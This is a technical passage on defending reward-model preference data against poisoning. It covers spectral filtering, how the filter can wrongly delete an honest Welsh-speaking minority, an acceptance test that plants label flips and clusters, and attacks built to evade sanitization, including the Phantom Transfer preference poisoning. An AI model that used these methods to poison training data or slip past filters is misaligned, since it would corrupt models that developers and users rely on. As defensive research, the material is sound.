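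All such methods need some other information about the genuine data. Jain and colleagues show that no method works if both ε and the genuine variance are unknown. In their example, 90% of the values are zero and 10% equal some other number. The 10% may be genuine, or an attacker may have planted them in data that were all zero. The observed data are the same in both cases, but the true means differ.

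### Signs that the filter has failed

If the top eigenvalue stays above the threshold no matter how many comparisons the filter deletes, the genuine data probably have heavier tails or a different covariance than the developer assumed.

The number of deletions is another sign. If the threshold fits the genuine variance, a condition that *Robust Generalized Method of Moments* (2021) makes explicit, at least half of the deleted comparisons should be false on average. At most εn comparisons are false, so the filter should delete at most 2εn on average. The Gaussian version in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* has a tighter limit of 1.5εn, because fewer than a third of the points it deletes are genuine. The cut-off is random, so a single run can delete more than the average by chance, and the developer should run the filter several times. If it regularly deletes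 more than 2εn, either ε is too low or the filter is deleting too much genuine data.

The developer should also check what the deleted comparisons have in common. If a language, topic or annotator group makes up 3% of the data but 60% of the deletions, the cause could be an attack or an unusual group of honest people.

### An honest minority that looks like an attack

Suppose 3,000 of the 100,000 comparisons have Welsh prompts, each with one response in Welsh and the other in English. The difference vectors for these comparisons have a component of +20 or −20 along the direction v that separates the two languages, depending on the order of the responses. Welsh speakers prefer the Welsh response 73% of the time, which is a logit of 1.

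The developer whitened the data with trusted English pairs, which hardly vary along v, and added a small constant to every eigenvalue so that whitening would not stretch such directions too far. The English comparisons therefore have a variance of 0.01 along v, while the whole dataset has a variance of about 0.03 × 400 = 12 along v, by far the largest in any direction.

With ε = 2%, the filter considers the 2,000 highest scores in each round. Every Welsh comparison scores about 400 and every English one scores less than 1. The first round almost certainly deletes 2,000 Welsh comparisons, and the second deletes the other 1,000. The top eigenvalue then falls below 1.52 and the filter stops. It has deleted 3% of the data, which is less than 2ε, so the eigenvalue and the number of deletions both look acceptable. Only the breakdown by language shows that all the deleted comparisons were Welsh.

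| | Welsh comparisons kept | Welsh comparisons deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Variance along v | 12 | 0.01 |
| Sampling error along v, in the logit of a Welsh comparison | 0.04 | 1.4 |
| Typical logit error over all comparisons | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Change in a Welsh logit if an attacker flips 1,000 labels | about 1.4 | about 26 |

With a sampling error of 1.4, the reward has about a one in four chance of favouring English answers to Welsh prompts, even if nobody attacked the data. The typical error over all comparisons barely rises. The last row is the most worrying, because deleting the Welsh comparisons made the reward for Welsh speakers much easier to attack.

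### Remedies and their price

If the developer whitens and filters the Welsh comparisons separately, language no longer makes them stand out. But there are only 3,000 of them, fewer than the 4,096 features, and the corrected threshold for a group this size is about 5.5. An attacker who concentrates 1,000 false comparisons in this group controls a third of it and can move its mean by up to 1.2 without exceeding the threshold, compared with 0.07 in the full dataset. Each group also needs its own trusted pairs. The groups should depend on something an attacker can't easily choose, so a language detected from the text is safer than one an annotator declares.

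The developer can cap the filter's deletions at, say, 10% of any group. Most of the Welsh comparisons would survive, but the top eigenvalue would stay at about 11. With ε = 2%, the bound on how far planted points may have moved the mean would rise from 0.10 to 0.44. Early halting in the tests by Anderson and Phillips involved a similar tradeoff. A cap also protects an attacker who hides planted points in a small group.

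**Review by hand.** Trusted annotators can relabel a random sample of the deleted comparisons. Suppose two honest annotators agree on 70% of ordinary pairs. If half of the deleted labels were flipped, a reviewer would agree with only about 50% of them, and about 50 relabelled pairs would usually reveal the difference. The difficulty is finding reviewers who can judge Welsh answers. Relabelling can also miss invented comparisons. Baumgärtner and colleagues paired well-written planted replies with replies that people had already rejected, so an honest reviewer might agree with the labels. Reviewers should therefore also read the deleted responses together and look for a repeated product or opinion.

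One can also score comparisons by how much they harm predictions on trusted data, so that unusual but harmless comparisons are kept. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias did this with influence functions on about 8,500 pairs of summaries, using 100 trusted pairs. Removing the worst 10% raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter reward model by 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant. These scores take less computation for a linear reward, because the matrix of second derivatives has only d rows and columns. But they would not detect an attack on a topic that the trusted pairs don't cover.

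The same conflict arises in fairness research. *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering* (2022) points out that outlier-robust training ignores examples with high loss, while methods that protect minority groups give those examples more weight. However, *DORO* (2021) found that training for the worst-off groups gave poor and unstable results on a criminal-justice dataset, and that removing outliers fixed the problem.

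### An acceptance test

Before using the reward, the developer can attack their own data and see whether the procedure recovers.

1. Fit the reward with the full procedure and call the result θ₀.
2. Keep the real difference vectors, but draw new labels from the model, with P(o = +1) = σ(θ₀·x). The true weights are now known to be θ₀.
3. Plant one kind of corruption at ε/2, ε and 2ε, then run the whole procedure again, including whitening and filtering.
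4. Measure the typical logit error against θ₀, overall and within each group.
5. Repeat the planting with the original labels, and count how many trusted comparisons change their ranking.
6. Run the procedure with nothing planted, and compare its loss on trusted comparisons with that of a plain logistic fit.

The last step measures how much the defence worsens performance when there is no attack. Each run takes seconds on a GPU once the embeddings have been computed, so the developer can try hundreds of variations. Different kinds of corruption test different parts of the procedure.

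| What to plant | What it tests | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Threshold and whitening | The filter deletes more than a few comparisons |
| Flips at random | The fit | Predictions change by more than a little |
| Flips furthest out along one direction | Curvature and coverage | The logits of a rare group change sharply |
| A tight cluster of long vectors | Filter on difference vectors | Many planted vectors survive |
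| Shorter vectors that contradict θ₀ | Filter on gradients | The top eigenvalue rises but the filter deletes nothing |
| Honest comparisons from a rare group | Protection of minorities | The filter deletes most of them |
| Real text that praises one product | The whole procedure, including the embedding | The reward ranks such text above good ordinary answers |

For the last row, Baumgärtner and colleagues provide a rough threshold. Their attacks generally carried over to the language model only if the reward model ranked planted replies above the originally preferred ones at least 82.8% of the time. That figure comes from one family of older models, so a developer should aim well below it. They also found that a reward model trained on clean data rarely picked a poisoned language model's planted replies until those replies were in the majority. They therefore recommend a trusted source for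 the reward data, or at least separate sources for the reward model and the language model's initial fine-tuning.

### Attackers who know the filter

Passing the test shows only that the procedure handles the attacks the developer thought of. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) studied attackers who knew which of five cleaning rules the defender used. The rules included removing points far from the class average, far from their neighbours, or poorly fitted by the model. Earlier attacks failed against these rules, but the new ones, which added 3% poisoned data, raised a linear classifier's test error from 3% to 24% on spam detection and from 12% to 29% on film reviews.

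The attacks placed many points close together, which makes each look normal to a rule that checks distances between neighbours. They also chose the points by optimisation, requiring each to pass the rule. Koh and colleagues found that poisoned points need not have a high loss, and that a stronger penalty on the weights can make a model more vulnerable. The penalty stops the model from fitting the false labels, so the gradients of the mislabelled points stay large. But a penalty was the most useful defence in Yang and colleagues' label-flipping tests, so its value depends on the attack.

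All five rules score points one at a time. A tight cluster that evades them raises the variance in one direction, which the spectral filter checks. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) argues that attackers can also break defences based on the covariance spectrum. This is plausible for fixed-quota versions. An attacker can also evade the full filter, but only by keeping the shift in the mean within the threshold's limit, which is 0.07 in the running example. Splitting the planted points among several perpendicular directions gives the same total shift. The bound already assumes that the attacker knows R, so publishing the filter doesn't weaken the bound.

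Keeping the data secret from attackers helps less, in principle, than one might expect. Blanc and Valiant (2024) prove in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* that any algorithm that withstands attackers who must choose their corruptions before seeing the sample also withstands attackers who see it first, if it is run on a random subsample of a larger dataset. The proof needs a dataset of order n⁴ to protect a subsample of n. For n = 100,000 that is about 10²⁰ comparisons, far too many to collect.

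The filter's guarantee also fails if most of the data come from one biased source. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues instructed a language model to favour something, such as the United Kingdom, while writing short answers to ordinary prompts. They then deleted every answer in which they could detect the preference. Models fine-tuned on the remaining answers still picked it up. The effect persisted despite 11 defences applied to the data, including two spectral methods on embeddings and rewriting every answer. The data were not preference comparisons, and in the main tests all of them were poisoned, so there was no honest majority for a filter to rely on. The effect depended on the percentage of the data that was poisoned, not on the number of examples. Draganov and colleagues recommend checking where data come from and auditing the model after training.

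### Average error and rare prompts

The problem in the Welsh example can arise whenever the difference vectors vary little along some direction. Suppose the root-mean-square logit error over ordinary comparisons is e, and the difference vectors have variance λ along a principal direction v. An error of size a in θ along v adds λa² to e², so a can be as large as e/√λ. If λ = 0.01, the error in θ can be ten times as large as in a direction with variance 1. If e = 0.1, which is excellent on average, a could be 1, and the logit of a Welsh comparison with a component of 20 along v could be wrong by 20.

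*Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression* (2022) found a similar pattern in experiments on ordinary linear regression. As a minority group's share of the data shrank, predictions for that group became less robust to false labels, while robustness for the majority changed little.

The best reply is that this is a limit of the data. If hardly any genuine comparisons vary along v, no estimator can determine the weight there, and a method that claimed to do so would be guessing. The developer can find out which responses are affected by computing

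s(x₀) = √(x₀ᵀΣ⁻¹x₀),

where x₀ is the difference between the response and a reference answer. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error in the logit of x₀ is at most e·s(x₀). Typical comparisons have s ≈ √d = 64. A Welsh comparison has s ≈ 210 after the filter has deleted its group, so it stands out clearly.

Adding only 500 trusted Welsh comparisons fixes the problem by raising the variance along v from 0.01 to about 2, which lowers the factor 1/√λ from 10 to 0.7.

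The reply is weaker once the reward is in use, because training a language model against a reward favours the responses that score highest. If the reward is wrong along v, responses that were rare in the comparisons can become common during training. The developer therefore needs to keep computing s on samples from the model during training, and collect new comparisons when s rises.
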